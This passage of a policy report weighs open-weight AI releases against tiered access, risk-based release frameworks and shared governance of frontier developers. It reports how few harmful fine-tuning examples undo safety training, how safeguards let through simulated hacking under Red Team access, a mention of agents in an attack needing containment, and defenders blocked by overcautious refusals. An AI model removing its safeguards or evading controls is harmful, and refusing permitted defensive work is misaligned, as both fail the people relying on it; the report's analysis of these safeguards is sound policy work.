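Mozilla has an interest in these numbers because it makes open-source software, signed the July letter supporting open weights and wants more investment in open AI tools. Nagle is the chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which also promotes open-source software. His finding that closed models dominate is more credible because his employer would have hoped for a different result.

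The low revenue share is weak evidence that open models have little effect. If a company replaces a closed model with an open one at an eighth of the price, suppliers earn less and the company keeps the savings. The revenue share is a better indication of who can pay to develop the next model. Developers of open models earn little from this use, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether their commercial strategies are viable in the long term.

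### What routing data leave out

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. If open models had a third of the usage on OpenRouter and a tenth everywhere else, their overall share would be about 10%. A one-third share on OpenRouter would therefore be weak evidence that open models do a third of the world's AI work.

The missing 99% could change the result in either direction. Routing data exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which mostly use closed models, and purchases that companies make directly from closed developers. Nagle told Eastwood that OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models, since its purpose is to let them switch between models. But the data also exclude everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines. For this reason, the House committees warned that spending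 on routers could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

Nagle and Yue also left out retrained models, because they do not trade on a standard market. Routing data can therefore miss companies like Airbnb and Anysphere, which are among the biggest beneficiaries of open weights.

Any single percentage also goes out of date quickly. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) reports that Chinese open models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025. By October 2026, the three most used models on the service were all Chinese, according to Reuters.

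### Who has the chips

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but far fewer people can run a large one, and fewer still can train one. Gomes summarises a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of the places where cloud companies rent out accelerators. Only 39 countries had a public cloud region (a group of data centres that a provider sells as one location), and only 30 had a region with accelerators. China and the United States had 49 of the regions with accelerators, and all other countries had 52.

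Lehdonvirta and colleagues divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running trained models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Open weights help the Compute South most, because its countries can run and adapt models they could not have trained. Countries in the Compute Desert can still run small models on ordinary servers and keep their citizens' data within their borders.

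Counting regions makes computing power look more evenly spread than it is, because one region may contain far more chips than another. Epoch AI compared the performance of AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total, China about 15%, and all other countries together roughly a tenth. Neither measure shows who controls the chips, because an American company may own a data centre in Africa or Asia.

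In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's open-weight model on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). DeepSeek's weights were free to download, but Malaysia could not choose the hardware without considering how the United States would react.

### Why a downloaded model does not produce the next one

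Training a model takes far more computing than adapting one. Eighty Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need almost six years to do the computing that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. Adapting the model with a thousandth as much computing would take the same chips about two days. A mid-sized company can afford to adapt a model this way but will probably never try to train one on that scale.

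An organization that downloads an open-weight model lacks more than the chips to train its own. It can't tell from the weights which data the developer used, how the developer cleaned the data or which experiments failed. It can still use the downloaded model to generate training examples for a new model, or as the new model's starting point, as Kimi K2.5 was for Composer 2. But the new model inherits many of the original's strengths and weaknesses.

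Sharma argues that users of open-weight models still depend on developers for future releases. Moonshot cannot take Kimi K2.5 away from Cursor, but it can decline to publish a successor or publish it on worse terms. It has already moved towards worse terms with Kimi K3, whose licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Beijing has also reportedly discussed export controls that could take such decisions away from Moonshot.

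Open weights give more lasting independence to users with stable needs than to companies that have to keep up with the frontier. A model that handles refund requests well today will probably still do so in two years, so Airbnb could keep an old version of Qwen for a long time. But Cursor competes with programming tools built on the newest models, and it would soon lose customers if it kept an ageing base model.

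### Does openness leave concentration intact?

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known objection to the pluralist case for open models in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They examined the data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build and run an AI system, as well as the model itself. They accepted that openness can let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, because a few large companies still control most of the other resources. They also argued that such companies use the language of openness to resist regulation and strengthen their own position.

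The distribution of chips and revenue supports the view that open-weight models redistribute only limited power. Many customers who leave a closed developer will run their open model on servers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which increases those companies' sales. Krikorian adds that publishing a model's weights does not open the software that connects it to a user's files, memory and tools. In his view, power is moving to that software as models become interchangeable, and the large developers are already closing it off.

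Pluralists can reply that a customer can benefit from an alternative without owning the whole industry. Competition is also stronger among hosts than among developers. When several companies run the same open-weight model, they have to compete on price and speed, and a customer who dislikes one host can switch to another and keep the same model, which is impossible when only the developer may offer it.

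Mozilla found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and it credits much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek. Cheaper chips and better algorithms must have contributed too, so the effect of open models remains uncertain. Large customers can also threaten to switch to open models more convincingly, because they would save more. At the average prices in Nagle and Yue's study, a company that uses a trillion tokens a year would save $1.63 million a year by switching. If switching cost $1 million, the company would recover that in about seven months. A company that uses a hundredth as much would save $16,300 a year, which would not pay for an engineer to make the switch.

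Nagle and Yue found that many customers pay for closed models even when a cheaper open model that scores better on standard tests is available. They estimate that switching to these open models would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. But they cannot separate the effects of switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. Some of these are good reasons to stay, so the true savings would be smaller.

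**Cut-offs.** R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the US government's order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. A customer that had prepared for a cut-off could have moved some of its work to an open model within days. Many would have struggled. In Mozilla's survey, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into regular use, compared with 63% for closed models. AI projects succeeded 67% of the time with help from an established supplier and 33% when organisations did everything themselves. Krikorian advises developers to keep a second, open model ready, which costs money long before the model is needed.

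A company can refuse the terms a developer dictates if an open model does the job well enough. With such a model, the Pentagon could also have refused Anthropic's terms in their dispute, so this freedom does not always protect the weaker party.

The objection and the reply can both be correct. Open models improve customers' bargaining position over today's products, while Widder and colleagues are mainly concerned with who decides what the industry builds. Pluralists who fear domination need more than a better bargaining position. An open model several months behind the leader can hold down the price of customer support, but it may not be enough to counter a developer that uses a much stronger model internally and doesn't sell it.

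### A few suppliers of open models

The open ecosystem also has powerful suppliers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen family had over 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, more than any other model family. According to longform.social's account of the paper, Chinese developers made seven of the ten models downloaded most in November and December 2025.

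Downloads are an imperfect measure of dependence, since one company may download a model repeatedly while another may serve millions of people from a single copy. The Chinese lead is also uneven. *The ATOM Report* (2026) compares each model's adoption with a target for its size class. Two large American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. This casts some doubt on the House committees' finding that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative, although newer Chinese models have appeared since.

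The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid about $5 billion to remove. They argue that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, and that the Chinese government wants lasting foreign dependence in return. They also warn that an AI model can be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because people rename it and build it into other products.

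Sharma, who shares much of this concern, thinks the comparison fails for the weights because a supplier cannot control a version that a customer has already downloaded. She calls today's dependence shallow, since a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter is not locked in. Developers of regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. She thinks the danger will grow if engineers, tools and retrained models accumulate around one country's models faster than users can move them. Uren is more sceptical of the committees' security argument, which he finds vague because any AI system can have hidden flaws and careful companies already check for them.

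Cursor may soon show how hard it is to stop using Chinese models. It told the committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk". Moonshot had not cut Cursor off. The pressure came from the United States, where the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use. Downloading the model protected Cursor from its supplier but not from pressure by its own government. Cursor may also have a commercial motive, because its new owner develops the competing Grok models.

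Nvidia may gain a different kind of influence by buying Hugging Face, the main library of open models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the purchase for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the platform open. Nvidia also sells the hardware for running open models and publishes its own, which compete for attention on the site. Hugging Face (2026) describes Nvidia as the strongest contributor among the big technology companies that publish there.

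Nvidia's chip sales give it a reason to keep its promise, but less reason to help open models run well on other companies' chips. DeepSeek has designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese processors, and Sharma reports that eight Chinese chip makers had its latest model running on the day it was released. The owner of Hugging Face could favour one kind of hardware through search rankings, default settings or technical support without removing a single model. Others could copy the weights to a rival site, but would also have to persuade millions of users to look there.

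### What a commons would require

Defenders of open models often call them a commons, a resource that a community owns and looks after. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the term more strictly, building on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without selling them or handing them to the state. The successful communities had clear membership, linked what people took to what they contributed, and let people affected by the rules help change them. They also monitored one another, punished violations in proportion to their seriousness and settled disputes cheaply.

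By this standard, a model that anyone can download is usually not a commons. Airbnb can use Qwen for free, but it has no vote on what Alibaba trains next and no duty to contribute data, money or safety tests. Copying the weights does not deplete them, so there is no danger of overuse. The scarce resources are chips, electricity and the labour of preparing good data, and Alibaba alone decides how to use its own.

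Some projects have shared more than the finished model. The BigScience collaboration trained openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. Data cooperatives let members decide together who may use their information, and federated learning lets hospitals, for example, train a common model without pooling patient records. Garrido-Merchán regards these approaches as related, though few cover data, compute and models at once.

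Public money alone does not create a commons either. According to Shrivastava, India's government offers access to 38,231 accelerators at about 40% below the market price, which helps developers who could not otherwise afford them. The House committees propose an American programme with public computing, shared testing and lawful access to closed frontier models for training. Either programme could enable more developers to train models. But if officials alone choose who gets computing time, developers will depend on a government instead of a company.

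A group of universities or smaller countries could afford to train a shared model. At $3 an hour for each H100, the computing that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5 would cost about $12 million, not counting failed experiments, data and salaries. Keeping up with the leading models would cost much more, and each member of the group would be tempted to let the others pay and then download the result.

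A community that publishes its model's weights can no longer exclude anyone from using the model, including people who contributed nothing or broke its rules. Shared control of compute and data would help, because only a community that also governs those resources can still refuse people computing time, data and a vote on the next model.

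## Giving access by user, by risk and by date

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same permanent access. A developer that keeps the weights can limit access to particular users, publish only the models that pass a safety test, or delay publication until defenders have had time to prepare. Most proposals leave these choices to the developer.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. A hosted model lets people use the tool without having the information. Under structured access, the developer designs how users interact with the system so that they cannot easily do harm with it, and cannot escape the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it.

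Withholding part of the information works less well. Microsoft researchers who worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users could generate text only if they found a substitute for that code online, and those who did had full use of the model. Shevlane concludes that no partial disclosure teaches people enough for the good uses of a technology without also teaching them enough for the bad ones.

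Structured access relies partly on use controls, which determine who may use a system, for what purpose and how often. It also needs controls that stop users from retraining the model or copying it through distillation. A developer could still approve a customer's changes and make them on its own servers, or run an outside researcher's analysis tool on the weights and send back the results. The operator can also later close an account, tighten a rule or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

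Shevlane acknowledges that this seems to centralise power in AI developers. He answers that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubts that spreading a technology spreads power. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no say over how others use it. Those who already have authority may gain most, since an employee cannot simply decide to put the boss under AI surveillance.

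This is a good answer about surveillance but a weaker one about self-defence. A hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software needs the tool itself far more than a say in how others use it. Shevlane's first answer also depends on outside rules, but when developers began to restrict access to hacking capabilities in 2026, they largely wrote the rules themselves.

### Vetted defenders in 2026

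In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It instead gave a group of organisations access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners and announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

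OpenAI tried to admit more people and rely on identity checks, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) explains. In October, Anthropic moved closer to this approach by merging Glasswing with its broader Cyber Verification Program. Both companies now sort defenders into tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigate attacks, analyse malware, confirm flaws |
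| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group of organisations, vetted together with the US government | Test power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks, with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Do defensive work with fewer refusals, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
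| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Simulate attacks, with fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and access to specialised hacking models |

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Ordinary customers can use it with standard safeguards.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers what an applicant does, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, how well the applicant protects its own systems, and whether a government could compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It also requires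 individuals to have a paid account and a physical security key. Neither company publishes its current number of members on its programme page, so the best available count is the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June.

Both companies can monitor users after admitting them. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can detect misuse, and it may limit or withdraw anyone's access. OpenAI concedes that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

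### How much depends on vetting

Anthropic tested its tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated hacking challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

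That is a success rate of 68%. The model's rate with no safeguards was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). On these challenges, the technical safeguards gave no protection against anyone with Red Team Access. Anthropic still blocks some activities in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise the public's safety depends on whether the company admitted honest people and those people protect their accounts. The challenges simulate attacks, so the many blocks under Defense Access do not show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

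The benefits look large. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and it thinks the true number is higher. ETV Bharat notes that the figure comes from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The figure also doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, and Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

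### A private gatekeeper for self-defence

Axios reported that leading models were still frequently refusing many defenders' requests in August. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) says Claude's safeguards stopped him while he was studying new configuration options in a common programming tool. He objects that Mythos went only to organisations "hand-selected by Anthropic". This meant an unelected company was deciding who could use the best available means of defence.

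Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose who got access. It wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, so admitting everyone would have helped attackers too. Starting with the makers of widely used software was also sensible, because fixing that software protects people who never had access to Mythos. But a town's water company may also run old software that none of the partners maintain. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, a thousand times as many as were in Glasswing in June.

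Whoever decides on access may also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs. In October its programme was not yet taking applications from companies that wanted to use the less restricted models to build such scanners for their own customers. There may be good safety reasons for this, since a scanner's customers are harder to vet, but it also means Anthropic controls what some of its competitors can sell. Because the US government has a part in the highest tier, a foreign electricity company may also need Washington's goodwill to test its grid with the best model.

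Rejected applicants have little recourse. Members of Anthropic's programme can use a form to contest a wrongly blocked request, according to a company email published by Fintable (2026). The programme's public page lists reasons for refusing an applicant but describes no way to appeal a refusal. OpenAI's support staff told one applicant that the company's verification "does not support retries or appeals", in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*.

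In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports losing approved access through a technical fault and then failing the new identity check. Nobody has confirmed the details, but OpenAI admits on its help pages that its own error disrupted some members' access, and warns that reapplying may not restore it.

Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and an independent appeal would answer much of the objection. De Mooy has asked for similar protections when governments review models. A public body could hear appeals without running the programme. Until such a body exists, rejected defenders can use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused its requests.

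### Release by level of risk

Tiers can also apply to models. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as only approved scientists can use medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other people could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could not get the weights. If no arrangement were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

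They leave the thresholds to public AI safety institutes and their experts. Without common thresholds, one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the same danger, so the comparison is better evidence of inconsistent testing than of danger from R1.

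Even if only approved researchers can download a model's weights, the risk of a leak can be high. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. If a thousand researchers have the weights and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Giving researchers access through a sandbox is safer because the operator can close a dishonest researcher's account, whereas it cannot retrieve weights that have been downloaded.

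Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, turn the idea into a procedure for developers. Some of them work for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and the others for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specialises in AI safety. Their procedure has six stages:

1. **Risk identification.** The developer lists the ways in which people could misuse the model or cause accidents with it.
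2. **Risk thresholds.** It decides how much risk is unacceptable, considering where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm.
3. **Risk analysis.** It retrains the model for harmful tasks to find out what an attacker could get from the weights, and estimates the marginal risk of publishing them.
4. **Risk evaluation.** It places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
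5. **Risk mitigation.** It adds safeguards, mostly before publication, because few work afterwards.
6. **Risk governance.** It assigns responsibility for the model within the company, while hosts and firms that adapt the model set up controls of their own.

A developer publishes the weights of a model rated green and suspends the release of one rated red. It can release a yellow model in stages or only to vetted users. The thresholds are stricter than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the modified model for people who lack the skill to remove them.

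Z.ai followed this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access to a hosted version, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is evidence that a developer committed to open weights will accept a delay, but not that the company would withhold a model that failed its evaluations. Z.ai also ran the process and helped write the framework that praises the process.

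The main weakness of the procedure is the developer's discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four considerations in the second stage, which a company under commercial pressure could interpret very loosely. Society's resilience is especially hard to judge, because a model published in Beijing also reaches countries with weak hospitals and unprotected networks. If a model rated green later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it.

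Tse and colleagues also exclude the risk that people lose control of a model, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases that risk. The July attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI could contain its agents only because it was running them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most safeguards are easy to remove from a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Other researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples can restore it. Developers might do better to keep that knowledge out of the training data from the start.

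O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first used automated filters to remove texts from the training data if they might help someone make biological weapons. They then acted as attackers and retrained the finished models on the kind of text the filters had removed.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens of text. That is more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models.

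However, the attack used little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about nine hours. A state could use thousands of times as much compute, although it would also need the right texts. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

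A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities. This probably makes filtering less suitable for computer security than for biology. A developer can leave papers on making viruses more dangerous out of the training data, but a model that learns to repair software from ordinary code also learns to recognize flaws.

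The developer makes this choice once, before training, and it applies to everyone who downloads the model, so vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge as terrorists. A developer could keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted biologists, which would protect the public better than publishing it. But those biologists would depend on the developer to grant them access, just as the defenders who apply to Anthropic do.

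### Publishing on a schedule

A developer can also promise to publish a model's weights after a fixed delay. Defenders then know how long they have to use the adaptation buffer, and companies that want a downloadable model know when to expect one. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the success of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases, which outside developers cannot plan around.

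The institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a condition on the antitrust protection that leading AI companies want from Congress. The companies want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without the risk that a court treats some of their agreements as illegal collusion. Companies that claimed the protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

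Independent evaluators would therefore have a say, which Z.ai's procedure does not give them. The government could in principle withdraw the antitrust protection from a company that broke its promise.

The trade gives something to both sides of the dispute over governability and pluralism, but each has reason to be wary. Pluralists fear collusion among a few strong companies, and antitrust law is one of the public's protections against it. Advocates of governability may worry that a schedule will put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test would upset customers who had planned for the release.

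The institute admits that suitable models may be hard to find. They must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the company's best work. An older model is more likely to meet the last two requirements but less likely to meet the first. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, so an American model published after 12 months would be five to eight months behind them.

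### A 12-month delay against a rival's four

Suppose that in January an American developer launches a hosted model that can find serious software flaws. The developer gives vetted defenders access immediately and promises to publish the weights the following January. In May, a rival publishes an equally capable model.

From January to May, the delay keeps the ability away from attackers who cannot get past the operator's safeguards. After that they can download the rival's model, so waiting another eight months adds little safety. During those eight months, companies that want to run their own model start building on the rival's. If a tenth of those still undecided commit to it each month (an invented rate), 57% will have done so by January. The rival may also have published a successor by then. If it stays four months behind, its best open-weight model will match what the American developer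 launched in September, and the weights the American developer publishes in January will be eight months behind it.

The result changes if the rival's model is weaker in the dangerous ability, or if both developers have to wait.

| What the rival does | When attackers can first download the dangerous ability | Extra safety from waiting after May | Users lost after May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an equal model in May | May | Little or none | Many |
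| Publishes a model in May that is equal at office work, but matches the hacking ability only in a November update | November | Six months | Many |
| Publishes a model in May that never gains the dangerous ability | The following January | Eight months | Many |
| Also waits 12 months under a common rule | The following January | Eight months | Few |

The second case is realistic, since Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by much more at attacking Chrome than in its general scores. A delay can still have some value in the first case if the rival's model needs a data centre while the American one would run on a laptop.

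A developer could avoid the worst outcome by promising to publish its model after 12 months or as soon as an equally dangerous model is available to download, whichever comes first. It would have to compare the models on the dangerous ability itself, after trying to remove their safeguards, because scores on general benchmarks could trigger the release too early. But if every developer made this promise, the least patient one would set the date for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse.

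A common 12-month rule would prevent that only if it also bound Chinese developers. They have no reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's trade, because they do not need American antitrust protection and already win users by publishing early.

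## Keeping operators few while dividing control over them

Tiers and publication schedules leave each developer in charge of its best models. Other proposals also accept that only a few organisations will hold such models, but divide authority over them among governments, shareholders, auditors or courts. Each proposal has to specify who can order a stop, who can refuse an order, what happens if the government is the abuser, and what outsiders receive.

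### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the West had a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of several competing companies. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end some of the useful rivalry that leads companies to examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and politicians who had promised voters a victory over China would find it hard to pause development.

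The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could expect the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably attack it earlier and harder. If it employed more people in more buildings than all the separate companies together, attackers might have more ways in. A government could instead require several companies to meet the same high security standard.

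The clearest effect of having a single project is that it would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the expertise to expose the project's misconduct, and competition would not push it to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Its founders could try to limit its power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project without rivals could drop them without losing customers to a competitor.

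Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because of the danger from concentrated power. It calls its note rough and the question very uncertain. In 2024 it assumed that governments could feasibly regulate a race among several companies. Two years later, Congress has passed no law to do so, which weakens that assumption and makes the alternative to a single project look worse. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens the concern about concentrated power. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms because it was a separate company with other customers and a right to sue. The managers of a government project would have found it much harder to refuse.

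Going from two developers to one does more harm than going from five to two, because with two, somebody outside each company still understands the technology well enough to notice misconduct. But even five developers may be too few to resist a government if they all answer to it.

### Laboratories that several governments share

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued since 2023 for a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories jointly controlled by several democracies. They would study how to make AI safe and develop defences against dangerous systems. He wants several laboratories so that the failure or capture of one would not decide the outcome. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, favours publicly chartered institutions. A charter can write an organisation's purpose into law, so that its managers cannot simply switch to more profitable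 work.

The voting rules determine how much of this control is shared. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run by several governments, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. In a Forethought interview about the series, Rose Hadshar discusses Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a possible model. Intelsat's members invested in a commercial service and had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, so it had a simple majority on its own. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, by contrast, each member state has one vote.

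An AI project modeled on Intelsat might attract the United States, which has most of the chips, but would give the other members little protection against an American president. One modeled on CERN would protect them better but give the United States less reason to join. A compromise would let the largest investor run daily operations but require several members to consent before the project trained a much stronger model or used one for military purposes.

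Money is another obstacle. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. CERN's budget is less than $2 billion a year. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's commitments run over many years, but laboratories with budgets like CERN's could not train the strongest models. They could still test other developers' models and build defences. No group of governments has yet created the network Bengio describes. Forethought presents its series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

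### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025) keeps a private company as the developer and spreads its ownership. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares, and the company would operate under the laws of its host country. Unlike a treaty organisation, the model uses existing institutions, such as stock exchanges, company law and property rights.

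Foreign shareholders would benefit if the company succeeded, which could make rivals less desperate to beat it. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two bitter rivals who know neither their own capability nor each other's would both take full precautions if investment halved their enmity. This result assumes that nothing else changes, and dividends may not do much to reassure a government that fears military defeat.

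Shares also spread profits more easily than control. Suppose a company's founders own 10% of its shares, with ten votes per share, while all other shares carry one vote each. The founders then have 53% of the votes, even if the other shareholders are spread across many countries. Even if every share carried one vote, wealthier people could buy more influence. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Anthropic's planned stock market listing might value it at more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, 1% of the company would cost $20 billion, while an equal share for everyone on Earth would be worth about $250.

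Foreign owners would have little protection against the host government. When the US Commerce Department's order took Fable offline in June 2026, foreign shareholders could not have kept it running, and they would have had to seek any compensation in American courts. Bostrom's model would therefore need an enforceable promise from the host government not to seize the company or favour its own citizens.

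| Design | Who can order a stop | Who can refuse an order | If the government is the abuser | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | The government | Its staff, who risk their jobs | Courts and the legislature can resist, but no rival developer can | Whatever access the government allows |
| Shared public laboratories | Member governments, under their voting rules | Members with a veto | Other members can object, and laboratories abroad can continue | Research and defences that the members agree to share |
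| Open Global Investment | The company's board or the host government | The company, through the host's courts | Foreign owners can protest or sue, but do not control the data centres | Profits, if they can afford shares |

### Evaluators inside the companies

All three designs would take years to set up. Checks on the existing companies could start sooner, and some started in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His first step was to place outside evaluators permanently inside each frontier developer, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

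By mid-October, Anthropic had given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on considerably different terms.

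| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six researchers | Six researchers for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Freely with pre-approved employees, and with others once OpenAI knows | With researchers who can explain the tests |
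| Publication | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories of information | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

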